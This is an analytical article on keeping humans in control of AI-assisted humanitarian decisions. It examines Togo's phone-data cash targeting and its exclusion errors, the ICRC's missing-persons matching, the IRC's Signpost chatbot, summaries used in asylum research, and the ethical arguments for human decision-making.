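# Human control over AI-assisted decisions in humanitarian work

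## What does it mean for people to stay in control of aid decisions?

Humanitarian organisations bring food, shelter, medical care and protection to people caught up in wars, disasters and epidemics. Many of their staff now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks that range from translating an interview to ranking households by how badly they need cash. Human control over AI-assisted decisions is the principle that a person should still decide what happens to the people concerned. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects and assists people in armed conflict, holds to this principle. Balthasar Staehelin, its head of delegation for East Asia, set it out in *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, a speech to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, on 8 November 2025. He said that however advanced AI becomes, "humans must always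 remain in control" wherever a decision affects someone's life, rights or dignity. AI can assist, he said, but it "cannot replace human judgement, empathy, and responsibility".

The statement combines three claims, and a reader may accept one while doubting another. First, it applies to decisions that affect lives, rights and dignity. Removing a family from a food list clearly qualifies, but the boundary is hard to draw because even planning a lorry's route can affect people's lives if the lorry arrives a week late. Second, control belongs to "humans". This rules out software making the final decision but leaves open which person should make it: the caseworker who meets the family, the manager who sets the budget, the engineer who picks a cut-off, or the family itself. Third, AI may help. The ICRC already uses it, for instance to look for missing people in photographs of documents and military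 identity tags.

Staehelin did not define control, and much of the later argument depends on what the word means. The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024 to give the principle some institutional form. It also demands human control over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, but ICRC's *Artificial intelligence* separates AI in the conduct of warfare from AI in humanitarian action. The principle's words about how advanced AI may become mean that it does not depend on machines being inaccurate. Even if a system outperformed every caseworker, a person would still have to make the decision, a position that is harder to defend than a warning about software errors.

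### Aid organisations and their principles

The humanitarian sector consists of United Nations agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, international charities and many local groups. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) coordinates the response to large crises and compiles the appeals for money. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) protects refugees and stateless people, and the World Food Programme supplies food and cash. "Affected people" here means the people a crisis has harmed and aid is meant to serve, whether or not it reaches them.

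Four principles formally govern humanitarian work. As OCHA's *Humanitarian Principles* (2011) defines them, humanity means addressing suffering wherever it occurs, to protect life and health and ensure respect for human beings. Neutrality means taking no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Impartiality means giving aid "on the basis of need alone", with the most urgent cases first and no distinction by nationality, race, gender, belief, class or political opinion. Independence means keeping humanitarian choices free of the political, economic or military aims of governments and other actors.

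The four humanitarian principles derive from the Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross Movement, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Principles* (2023). The UN General Assembly endorsed humanity, neutrality and impartiality in resolution 46/182 of 1991 and added independence in resolution 58/114 of 2004. Charities encounter the same ideas in a code of conduct for disaster relief and in the Core Humanitarian Standard, as UNHCR notes in its emergency guidance. *It's all relative* argues that the principles cannot have one fixed legal character, because the force and content of each depend on where an organisation takes it from, so organisations that share the principles may not share the same legal duties.

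Impartiality bears most directly on AI. If need alone decides who gets aid, any list that ranks one household above another is a claim about need, and that claim can be wrong. A formula that scores people by the state of their roof is impartial only to the extent that the state of a roof reflects need. The people on the list have reason to care whether it does. CDAC Network's *Principles of Aid*, a set of ready-made messages for aid workers to pass on, begins with the message that affected people have a right to humanitarian assistance.

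Besides following the four principles, aid workers are expected to "do no harm", meaning that aid should not leave people worse off. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, applies this to software in a May 2026 guide, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*. The guide gives the examples of an algorithm that marks the wrong family for exclusion and one that misclassifies a protection risk (a danger such as violence or exploitation). It also counts leaked data, the re-identification of individuals and surveillance as harms. Staehelin said that a system trained on incomplete, outdated or biased data can also hinder whole groups' access to aid.

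### The decisions that matter most

A decision is consequential here when it changes a person's access to aid, protection, legal status, family contact or medical care. Eight kinds of consequential decision recur across the sector.

| Decision | Question to settle | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Does the organisation record this person, and with which details? | Someone missing from the register drops out of every later selection |
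| Eligibility | Does the household meet a programme's criteria? | A family that qualifies receives nothing |
| Priority | Who comes first when supplies will not reach everyone? | Help arrives too late, or runs out |
| Removal from a list | Should a current recipient stop receiving aid? | A family loses support it has come to depend on |
| Refugee status | Does the person meet the legal definition of a refugee? | The person faces return to danger |
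| Tracing relatives | Do two records describe the same missing person? | A family mourns someone alive, or hopes on a false match |
| Referral for protection | Does this case need a specialist in, say, violence or child protection? | A survivor stays in danger, or private details reach the wrong hands |
| Medical triage | Which patient do staff treat first? | A patient deteriorates or dies while waiting |

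Aid workers use "targeting" to mean choosing who receives aid, which is very different from its military meaning. Earlier decisions also affect later ones. A programme can assess the eligibility of only the people on its register, so careless registration can exclude a family months before anyone considers its need.

Some of these questions are largely factual. Whether two photographs show the same man has a right answer, even if nobody can find it. Deciding who has priority also requires a value judgement. Complete files on an old man who lives alone and a mother of four would not settle which of them should eat first. Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham, who co-founded the data-collection platform KoboToolbox, make this point about aid in general in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*. They argue that such questions draw on data but "cannot be answered by data alone".

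### What the software gives a caseworker

The ICRC describes AI as the use of computer systems for tasks that people associate with human intelligence, such as planning, reasoning or learning. In machine learning, a branch of AI, developers train a system on data that then largely determine how it behaves. Two kinds of product matter most to a caseworker, the staff member who handles individual files, and they take very different forms.

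A predictive model takes recorded facts about a person or household, such as family size, location, wall material or patterns of phone use. It turns them into a number, a rank or a category, such as "0.8", "1,140th of 6,000" or "high risk". If the model is well calibrated, a poverty score of 0.8 means that surveyors found about eight in ten households with similar records to be poor. An aid worker cannot tell from the score whether a particular household is one of the other two. The score also cannot reflect anything nobody recorded, such as the death of the family's only earner last week.

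Mark Nowak's *AllotNet* (2026) lists the forms that such ranking takes in aid, including vulnerability scores, models that rank households from mobile-phone data, and proxy means tests, which are formulas that estimate a household's poverty from things that are easy to observe. Vinck and Pham describe another possible system, which would combine safeguarding reports, survey answers and location data to assign households a level of risk. A misclassified family could lose access to help without knowing it had been classified.

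A language model produces text, such as a summary of a case file, a translation, a draft letter or an answer to a question, by generating words that plausibly follow from the material a user supplies. When it invents something or leaves something out, the text still reads fluently. Suppose a woman mentions once, in an hour-long interview, that her brother-in-law has threatened her. If the summary omits the threat, a caseworker who sees only the summary has no cue to look further. The summary doesn't recommend a decision, but it still shapes one, because the caseworker won't refer her for protection over a threat they never read about. Vinck and Pham make this point when they write that AI used for transcription, translation and coding influences what gets "asked, retained, grouped together or highlighted".

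Three terms describe how software and staff divide the work. A decision-support system supplies analysis, rankings or recommendations to a person who formally decides. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each machine output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The last two differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a system looks for people who have registered twice and suspends the second ration card. With a human in the loop, the card keeps working until someone confirms the match, so delays at an overworked office waste some food. With a human on the loop, the card stops working at once and stays suspended unless staff restore it, so the same delays leave a wrongly matched family without food.

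Usage in the sector is looser than these definitions. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy defines human-in-the-loop as people guiding, validating, improving or overriding AI output before anyone acts on it, and insists that this be a continuous cycle rather than a single checkpoint. Nowak proposes a narrower rule for AllotNet, an experimental aid-allocation model not yet trained on real data, under which the software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. All of these arrangements specify where a person stands in the process, but don't guarantee that the person has the time or knowledge to disagree. Vinck and Pham therefore consider a human in the loop insufficient without a real capacity to intervene.

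### Money, need and the spread of AI

The question has become more urgent because organisations must now turn away more people. Official aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record, according to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Humanitarian aid, the part that pays for emergency relief, fell faster, by 35.8% to $15.5 billion. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the overall decline. These figures are preliminary, with final ones due in December 2026, but there is little doubt that aid is falling. The OECD projected a further 5.8% fall for 2026, and in June the OECD (2026) added that some large donors plan cuts until at least 2028.

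OCHA published the 2027 edition of its annual estimate of need, the Global Humanitarian Overview, on 7 December 2026. Some 234 million people need emergency assistance, and the UN and its partners are asking for $37 billion to help 148 million of them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). The plan therefore leaves out 86 million people even if it is fully funded. Aid also tends to reach fewer people than planned. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) set a target of 135 million people for 2026, at $33 billion, with a priority group of 87 million at $23 billion. Aid organisations reached 95 million, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026), while 31 million people with severe needs received nothing for lack of money or access.

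It is less clear how much of the 2026 appeal donors have paid. Hürriyet Daily News gives 45%, whereas Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) gives 71%, from UN data. Neither report states which total its percentage is based on, and the figures may differ partly because there are two totals for 2026. The shortfall can be larger for single agencies. UNHCR had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026 when it published its next appeal in November, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

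When the budget cannot cover everyone who qualifies, the order of a ranked list determines who receives aid, not just who waits longest. If a queue holds 9,000 households and the budget covers 6,000, a rule like Nowak's, under which software never rejects anyone, protects the household in place 6,001 only if a reviewer gets that far and has the power to move it up. Scale adds to the difficulty, since the World Food Programme (2026) plans to assist 91 million people in 2027, and an error affecting one per cent of them would affect 910,000 people.

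Scarcity may also drive organisations towards AI, though this is a matter of interpretation. Vinck and Pham call AI the "technology of humanitarian austerity" because it is meant to relieve more suffering with fewer resources. Nowak's stronger claim that "prioritisation at this scale has no manual alternative" goes too far, since Nowak's own literature review includes community-based targeting, in which local people help to choose the recipients. This method gives up some accuracy in return for legitimacy. The budget figures do support the more modest claim that a tool which saves staff time has become harder to refuse.

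Humanitarian workers have adopted AI faster than their organisations have written rules for it. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's May guide reports that 75% of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI tools for work, yet fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal AI policy. Both figures come from a January 2026 survey by the Academy and the non-profit Data Friendly Space, published as *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), which drew 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. In that survey, 75.0% of respondents used AI daily or weekly, up 4.6 percentage points from the Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025), which had 2,539 respondents.

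The guide changed the meaning of the second number. In the survey, 23.3% of respondents said their organisation had a formal policy, which is a share of people, not of organisations. A large agency with a policy may have supplied dozens of answers while a small charity supplied only one. Another 45% reported no policy, and 16% reported one in preparation. Respondents also chose to take part, so people interested in AI are probably over-represented, and the 75% may be too high for the whole sector.

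Regular use also does not mean that AI is choosing who gets aid. The most common uses were writing and editing, research, summarising and translation, mostly with commercial products such as ChatGPT. Fewer than one respondent in ten used AI for more technical work such as machine learning or forecasting, so the survey provides much more evidence about language models used near decisions than about predictive models used in making them. About 30% of respondents now use AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and can therefore move a task from human in the loop to human on the loop without anyone planning it. Staff of local organisations were the most frequent daily users of AI but the least likely to report an AI policy: 13% did, compared with 31% in international charities and 39% in UN agencies.

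## Where does AI already shape decisions about people in crisis?

Few aid workers build or run predictive models, but one such model has selected recipients of emergency cash in West Africa, and researchers have published its error rates in detail. Other AI systems in the sector leave the final choice to a person but influence the information that person uses. They propose matches for missing relatives, draft replies to people looking for shelter, and summarise the reports that asylum authorities consult. These uses differ in how much harm an error can do and in whether anyone can notice it.

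### Togo's poverty scores

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, after COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working. Recipients registered from a basic mobile phone and received roughly $10 every two weeks as mobile money. Novissi first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, who were identified by the occupations listed in a voter registry. Later that year the government wanted to work with the charity GiveDirectly to reach the rural poor. The government had no register of household incomes or possessions, and its last census, from 2011, had not covered wealth. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) developed and evaluated a way to choose recipients without such a register.

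They first identified the poorest areas, using other researchers' estimates of the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square of land in Togo. Those estimates came from satellite images, in which metal roofs and good roads tend to indicate wealth, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*. A population-weighted average of the squares gave a figure for each of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. The government opened the programme to the 100 poorest cantons.

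Next, the researchers scored people. In September 2020 interviewers telephoned subscribers in those cantons and collected usable answers about households and possessions from 8,915 of them. The researchers used a proxy means test to estimate each person's daily consumption from the answers. Togo's two mobile operators supplied records of when, where and for how long people called, along with their texts, data use and mobile-money transactions, but not what anyone said. From these records the researchers calculated around a thousand measures per subscriber. They then trained a model, made up of many small decision trees, to predict the survey-based estimate from the phone measures. The model could score anyone who had recently used a phone, including millions of people nobody had interviewed. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test. Much of that came from location,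 as a version that used only the places people called from reached 0.35.

The budget of about $4 million could cover 29% of the people who registered in the eligible cantons, so the programme ranked registrants by predicted poverty and paid the poorest 29%, rather than everyone above a set level of need. More than half of the people in the phone survey fell below the researchers' extreme poverty line of $1.43 a day.

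The government formally made the decisions by setting the number of cantons and giving the instruction to put the poorest subscribers first, but software applied that rule to each applicant. Registration, selection and payment all ran without face-to-face contact, so the officials who approved the rule did not meet the applicants. People at the cut-off lived on about $1.18 a day, so a mistake could deprive them of a $10 payment equal to roughly three-fifths of what they spent in two weeks.

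### How many of the poorest the model missed

Aiken and colleagues tested the method on the survey respondents by comparing the 29% whom the model would select with the 29% who were poorest according to the proxy means test. Recall, the share of the poor whom the model selected, was 47%. Precision, the share of those selected who were poor, was also 47% because the two groups were the same size. The exclusion error, the share of the poor whom the model missed, was 53%.

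In a group of 1,000 subscribers, 290 would count as the poorest, and the programme could pay 290 people. The model would select 136 of the poorest and miss 154, whose places would go to people who were better off. A lottery would reach about 87 of the poorest. The researchers ran the same comparison for other methods and repeated it for a hypothetical national programme.

| Selection method | Exclusion error in the 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error in the simulated national programme |
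|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Full proxy means test | no data | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

The two columns use different measures of poverty. The rural test treats the proxy means test as the true measure, although that formula accounts for only about 48% of the variation in household consumption. Some of the 154 people "missed" and some of the 136 "found" may therefore not have been among the poorest. The national simulation used a better measure, actual consumption recorded in a 2018 and 2019 survey. In that simulation, the phone model beat the geographic options by only two to five percentage points,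 and a simple rule that put farm workers first did slightly better than the model.

A full proxy means test would have missed far fewer people, but Togo could not have used one in 2020 because it lacked the current data on every household that the test requires. The 37% is a best case, since the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate over time. Nowak compares Novissi's 53% with 55 to 67% for the geographic options. That range mixes the two columns, which makes the phone model's advantage hard to judge.

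Nowak also describes the 53% as the error "as deployed", but it is an estimate for survey respondents, whether or not they had applied. Among the poorest respondents who had a voter card and managed to register, the model selected 61%, so the exclusion error for actual applicants was nearer 39%.

That lower figure excludes everyone who dropped out earlier. Only about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. Of those, 72% succeeded, and registration took four attempts on average. Applicants also needed a voter card, access to a phone, and a SIM card they had used in the preceding months. In the 2018–19 survey, 71% of rural men owned a phone but only 33% of rural women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but their test covered only phone users. An auditor could have checked every score and found no bias against women,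 even though most rural women had no phone of their own from which a score could be calculated.

The model also needed recent data. When the researchers used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14%, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic selection. An organisation that reused last year's model in a new emergency could therefore lose most of that gain.

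### Proxy means tests and the price of accuracy

The phone model is unusual, but formulas are a common way to select people. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests to choose recipients of social programmes. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, all of which had an exclusion error of at least 44%. Error rates depend partly on how many people a scheme can cover, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the review suggests that Togo's 37% would be hard to achieve in practice.

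*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot in Bangladesh that compared the phone method with its main alternatives in the same neighbourhoods. The researchers surveyed the consumption of 5,006 households in Cox's Bazar, a southern district that hosts many Rohingya refugees. With the households' consent, they obtained 1,578 measures of phone use for each phone number. They also asked groups of 12 to 25 residents to identify the worst-off fifth of their neighbours. The goal was to find the poorest 21% of households. The proxy means test found 52% of them, the phone model 32% and the residents 26%, while a lottery would have found 21%. The phone model's exclusion error was therefore 68%, well above the figure for Togo. One likely reason is that households in a small district resemble one another, which makes the poorest harder to identify.

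GiveDirectly, which ran the payments, says at the top of its own account that phone-based selection "matched survey-based methods". The measured accuracy contradicts this, and GiveDirectly acknowledges further down that the proxy means test was more accurate. According to the same account, agents on a national helpline spoke to the selected households, verified their identities, collected more details about their circumstances and helped them open mobile-money accounts. Households that the model did not select got no such call, so human contact could expose a wrong inclusion but not a wrong exclusion. Each excluded family missed out on about $300 according to the researchers, or $136 according to GiveDirectly.

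Accuracy also costs money. Screening a household for a proxy means test cost $1.25 in Bangladesh, against a median of $4 in published studies, whereas scoring one more phone subscriber costs almost nothing. To weigh money against errors, Aiken and colleagues assumed that a household's welfare depends on its consumption *c* as follows:

u(c) = c^(1−σ) / (1−σ), with σ = 3

Under this assumption an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much as another. The researchers added up welfare across all households without any programme (V₀), with perfect selection at no cost (V*), and with each real method (Vₘ). A method's score is the share of the possible gain that it delivers:

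Gₘ = (Vₘ − V₀) / (V* − V₀)

In Bangladesh, the proxy means test delivered 58.5% of the possible gain, the phone model 45.1% and selection by residents 38.8%. When the researchers applied the same calculation to Togo, the phone model did slightly better than the proxy means test (68.1% against 65.7%), even though it found only 50% of the poorest and the proxy means test found 63%. They attribute this to the cost of surveys, which would have left $78 for each recipient instead of $82. The Togo data also covered only households with a matching phone number, which makes the phone model look better than it is.

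Whether $4 more for each recipient justifies missing more of the poorest is a value judgement, and the choice of σ builds that judgement into the formula. At very high values of σ, which give the poorest more weight, the proxy means test does better in Togo as well. A minister could reasonably accept the cheaper method for the sake of total welfare, but the households it leaves out would get nothing in exchange.

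The choice between the phone model and a proxy means test depends mostly on a programme's budget per household screened. With surveys costing $4 per household, the phone model did better at budgets below about $15 per household in Bangladesh and $51 in Togo. Aiken and colleagues compared these thresholds with the social-assistance budgets of 95 countries. Under both thresholds, the proxy means test was better in 66 countries and the phone model in 10. In the other 19, the result depended on whether they assumed Bangladesh's or Togo's costs and accuracy. The comparison assumes a single payment soon after the survey. Reusing a proxy means test for several years spreads its cost, but its accuracy falls by about nine percentage points a year.

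Residents preferred community selection, the least accurate method, and were 35 percentage points more likely to call it fair than the phone-based method. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the researchers explained almost nothing about the phone model and the two payments differed in size and timing. The groups of residents also chose widows and widowers more often than the phone model or the proxy means test did. They may have been judging hardship that consumption figures do not capture. If so, some of their "errors" were disagreements about what counts as need.

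### Matching the missing

Unlike Togo's officials, caseworkers who trace missing people for the ICRC have individual cases to examine. A search usually starts when a family tells the ICRC or a national Red Cross or Red Crescent society who is missing, how they lost contact and where the person might be. Caseworkers used to check a limited number of databases and then ask colleagues in other countries to check theirs. The ICRC now has a search engine called Missing Persons Digital Matching, which compares the family's details with records held by its own delegations and by other organisations, including UNHCR and Médecins Sans Frontières. The organisations can compare their data without handing it over.

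Much of the difficulty comes from names, which staff in different countries may write in different alphabets or with different spellings. The tool looks for partial similarities in names and dates across languages, according to ICRC's *Missing Persons Digital Matching (MPDM) Tool* (2024). It can also compare faces. The ICRC has applied facial recognition to Trace the Face, a website where people post their own photograph hoping a relative will recognise them. Previously, families had to look through pages of pictures.

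The output is a set of possible matches. People then evaluate them and "determine the next course of action", in the ICRC's words. This keeps a human in the loop, because a person judges a match before the family is contacted. It leaves open whether one caseworker may confirm a match alone or a colleague must check it first.

A match can be a strong lead without showing where the person is now. Staff in Egypt, the first delegation to use the tool, were looking for someone they believed to be in Libya. The software found a likely record in Tunisia, in a database they might never have searched, and from there they learned that the person had crossed safely to Italy. They still had not found the person, and if they had phoned the family after the first match, they would have given them the wrong country.

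A missed match is harder to correct than a false one, because a caseworker can look at a false match and reject it but never sees a missed one, and the file stays open. Families may still find their relatives, since staff also search camps, hospitals, morgues and last known addresses in person.

Evidence of the tool's benefits is thin. In December 2023 Philippe Stoll, an ICRC technology adviser, told Root (2023), in *An inside look at ICRC's AI exploration*, that it had helped to "reunite many people". The ICRC's fact sheet on the tool reports that, in early results from 66 delegations, nine families were back in contact and more than 175 duplicate files had been found. Nine families is a small number, though finding duplicates is also useful. The task has since grown. ICRC's *Searching for the Missing, Reconnecting Families and Respecting the Dead* (2026) reports that the organisation was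 following 411,500 missing-person cases at the end of 2025. That year the ICRC received 178,329 new requests and established what had happened to 28,693 people, by all methods together.

The Egypt delegation reports solving four times as many cases as before. The ICRC credits this to better information from families, who now help staff plan the search and point out exact locations on maps and satellite images. But EuroMed Rights' *A study on the use of new technologies* (2025) concludes that AI is not yet widely used in the search for missing migrants, despite the attention it receives.

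### Answers for people on the move

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a refugee-aid charity separate from the ICRC, runs Signpost, an information service that people use through apps and social media to find a shelter, a clinic or a lawyer. In one query that the charity shared with reporters, a Salvadoran woman travelling through Mexico with her son asked for shelter and services for him. The chatbot replies with a list of providers in her area, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). The answer can decide where a family sleeps, even though no official has granted or refused anything. If a shelter on the list has closed, the family may find out only at night, in an unfamiliar city.

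*I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026) describes how the IRC tested an AI assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before using it with the public. Moderators, who normally answer the questions, and protection officers judged whether its replies were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. The share that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Jeannie Annan is the IRC's chief research officer, so this is an insider's account, but it includes the unflattering result that nearly one reply in four still failed. The IRC therefore had a person review every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

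The moderator sees both the question and the draft, and can correct the draft before anyone relies on it. Many moderators are displaced people themselves and may know from experience when an answer is useless. That puts them in a stronger position than someone who receives only a score. But checking takes time, and the reported gain in speed came from staff who were also supposed to catch the failures.

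The arrangement may also be temporary. The IRC writes that its trials showed a need for systems that "respond directly only when proven reliable". This implies that a person stays in the loop because the assistant still makes too many mistakes. Staehelin's principle for the ICRC does not depend on reliability in this way, at least for decisions that affect lives, rights and dignity. The two organisations could therefore use identical procedures today but adopt different ones once the pass rate reaches 99%.

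In 2026 the IRC counted 20 projects that use AI, though not all of them influence consequential decisions. One of the largest is aprendIA, which coaches teachers over WhatsApp. The IRC expects it to reach nearly a million children in Nigeria by the end of 2026, at an estimated $0.20 per child. A poor suggestion from aprendIA may spoil a lesson, but it does not remove anyone from an aid list. Annan says humans can audit or override everything the IRC builds.

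### Summaries behind an asylum decision

Asylum authorities need to know what an applicant would face at home, for example whether police protect women from violent relatives or whether an armed group controls a certain town. ACCORD, a department of the Austrian Red Cross, compiles reports on such conditions, known as country-of-origin information, in a public database called ecoi.net. Its staff use a customised version of ChatGPT to draft short English and German summaries of documents, according to *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, a study by London School of Economics master's students Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala.

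ACCORD's staff check the drafts for style and errors, and have caught details that the model made up. They also check the labels that help people find a document, such as country, date and topic. The reviewers are well placed to spot inventions because they have the source document at hand. But the official or judge who decides the asylum claim may see only the summary before choosing which documents to open. If the summary leaves out a paragraph on reprisals against returnees, the authority may, in the worst case, refuse the claim and send the person back to that danger.

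Nobody has shown that this has happened. The known errors are the ones that ACCORD's staff caught, and how many they missed is unknown. The study draws on a small number of interviews and reports that ACCORD had no department-wide framework for using AI as of December 2025. ACCORD also intends to use AI to sift large volumes of news and highlight the most relevant articles. The software, which now describes documents, would then also choose which ones staff read first, and an article it ranked too low might never be summarized.

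Lawyers for refugees are also getting AI tools. In July 2026, UNHCR presented a legal assistant that helps them establish which rights a refugee has under a particular country's law, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). Software may therefore come to help with both the evidence about a country and the legal argument in the same case, while a person still signs the decision.

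### Pilots and announcements

Much of what aid organisations present as AI for people in crisis has not reached them yet. The IRC plans to use satellite images to find children who are missing from census records, so that vaccinators can visit them. In October 2026 Annan expected pilots in Somalia to begin the following quarter. She projected that the tool could find 10 to 20% more children and lower the cost per child by 25%. The IRC is also testing software that reads handwritten records of malnourished children and flags those who have dropped out of treatment. Both projects would influence who receives medical care. For example, vaccinators would not visit a settlement that the satellite model missed.

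In November 2025, Staehelin said the ICRC was still testing AI for optimising delivery routes and dividing resources between locations. Two years earlier, Stoll had said that drones that look for landmines and a system for analysing patterns of violence were also being tested.

A UN initiative called Disha offers tools to help organisations decide where to send teams. It uses anonymised phone data to detect where people are fleeing during a disaster, and compares satellite images from before and after to estimate damage to buildings. The output is a map rather than a list of names. Phone data can mislead here as they did in Togo, because they don't show where people without phones went.

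A remotely steered aid truck is the most eye-catching project and the furthest from use. The World Food Programme's drivers already deliver food in amphibious trucks in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda, and the agency has lost many drivers in dangerous areas. It is working with the German Aerospace Centre on a version that an operator can steer from a container in a safe place, and field tests in Uganda are due in 2028. Armin Wedler, who coordinates the project at the German centre, told Geo News that a fully autonomous truck would be possible but that such settings require a human in the loop. Hungry crowds sometimes surround aid trucks, and he does not believe any algorithm could handle that safely.

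## Why should a person make the decision?

The ICRC wants people in control no matter how good the software becomes, so errors by systems like Togo's phone model cannot be its only reason. Defenders of human control also appeal to dignity, responsibility, judgement and the relationship between aid workers and the people they help.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | People have a claim to treatment as persons, not as data points. Software cannot grasp what is at stake for them. | Software alone should not settle a person's case. |
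| Responsibility | Someone must answer for a decision that can cost a family its food or safety. Software cannot make amends or take blame. | A person must answer for the outcome. |
| Judgement | The right decision can depend on facts that no rule or dataset anticipated. People can notice such facts and see why they matter. | A person should examine the particular case. |
| Relationship | Aid depends on presence, trust and empathy. Software can provide none of them. | People should deal directly with those they help. |

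Only the dignity and judgement arguments support having a person decide each case. An organisation could satisfy the others by having people answer for the outcome and stay in contact with families while software chose the recipients.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that any of these considerations justifies a general right to a human decision. Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people choose every system's data, design and goal, so no decision is purely a machine's. A demand for a human decision is therefore a demand that a person act at a particular time, after the software has classified an applicant. Huq questions whether a person's involvement at that point is what protects the applicant.

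### Dignity

Immanuel Kant held that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a related idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. The court said the law treated people as objects and deprived them of their rights. A family that loses its rations because of a score could make a similar complaint, since nobody considered what the loss would mean to them.

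The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Kapila (2026) takes the same view of aid in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, writing that AI can make aid more efficient but "cannot be coded to make moral choices". Togo's model estimated consumption from phone records. For a model like that, it matters little that a language model can describe hunger vividly, or that philosophers disagree about whether any machine could understand it.

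The argument supports a decision by someone who has actually considered the person affected, which is much more demanding than a signature. Its premises do not establish that having a human decide is enough. The German law left the order to shoot to the defence minister, and the court still found the law incompatible with human dignity. An official who signs off on 300 files a day may have no more idea than a computer of what each refusal will do.

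Huq objects that human attention can itself be degrading. An applicant may have to expose personal failings to a powerful stranger, who may be prejudiced or take a dislike to them. Some people might prefer an impersonal process. Huq also distrusts the word "dignity", which US Supreme Court justices have used in at least five senses. He suspects that the wish for a human decider is partly habit. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, likewise suggests that the public may in time call for decisions by AI.

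These points undermine the claim that people always feel more respected by a human official. They don't settle whether a person can be wronged without feeling it, as might happen when nobody has considered their case, and no survey could settle that. Huq also accepts that machines should not make decisions that involve morally charged judgements. Choosing whether an old man who lives alone or a mother of four should eat first is such a judgement, so by Huq's own standard, people should still make some of the hardest decisions in aid.

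### Responsibility

Someone who answers for a decision has to explain it, correct it if it was wrong and accept the consequences. In an account of how the ICRC wrote its AI policy, Pierrick Devidal, a senior policy adviser there, suggests that an organisation should probably not use AI if it cannot explain when, why and how it does so.

A person can be responsible for decisions without making each one. A finance minister answers for a tax formula without working out anyone's bill. In Togo, officials chose the rule that put the poorest subscribers first, and they could have chosen another. The law of war requires commanders to judge attacks, but the fact that someone must answer for an aid decision does not by itself give caseworkers a similar duty.

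Giving someone responsibility without control can make matters worse. In 2008 Indonesia renewed a national cash programme and drew up the lists of recipients through meetings with neighbourhood leaders, followed by a survey and a proxy means test. People protested about who was on the lists. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports that some village leaders resigned rather than defend the lists, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. An aid worker who has to read out a list produced by software and has no power to change it is in much the same position.

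Responsibility for a whole system also has a limit, because officials can know in advance that a method will miss about half of the poorest, but not which families it will miss. They cannot answer the complaint of a family that wrongly receives nothing by citing the average error rate. Someone must therefore be able to reopen a case, though not necessarily to approve each one beforehand. This depends on the family coming forward, and Annan observes that people in crisis have the least power to contest a technology's errors or opt out of it.

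### Judgement

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as a serious challenge because it seems to show what a person adds to a decision.

Software can also change what an organisation is deciding because, as Solove and Matsumi argue, automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted. A programme meant to find the families in greatest need, but which records only roofs, livestock and family size, will instead find families with poor roofs, few animals and many children.

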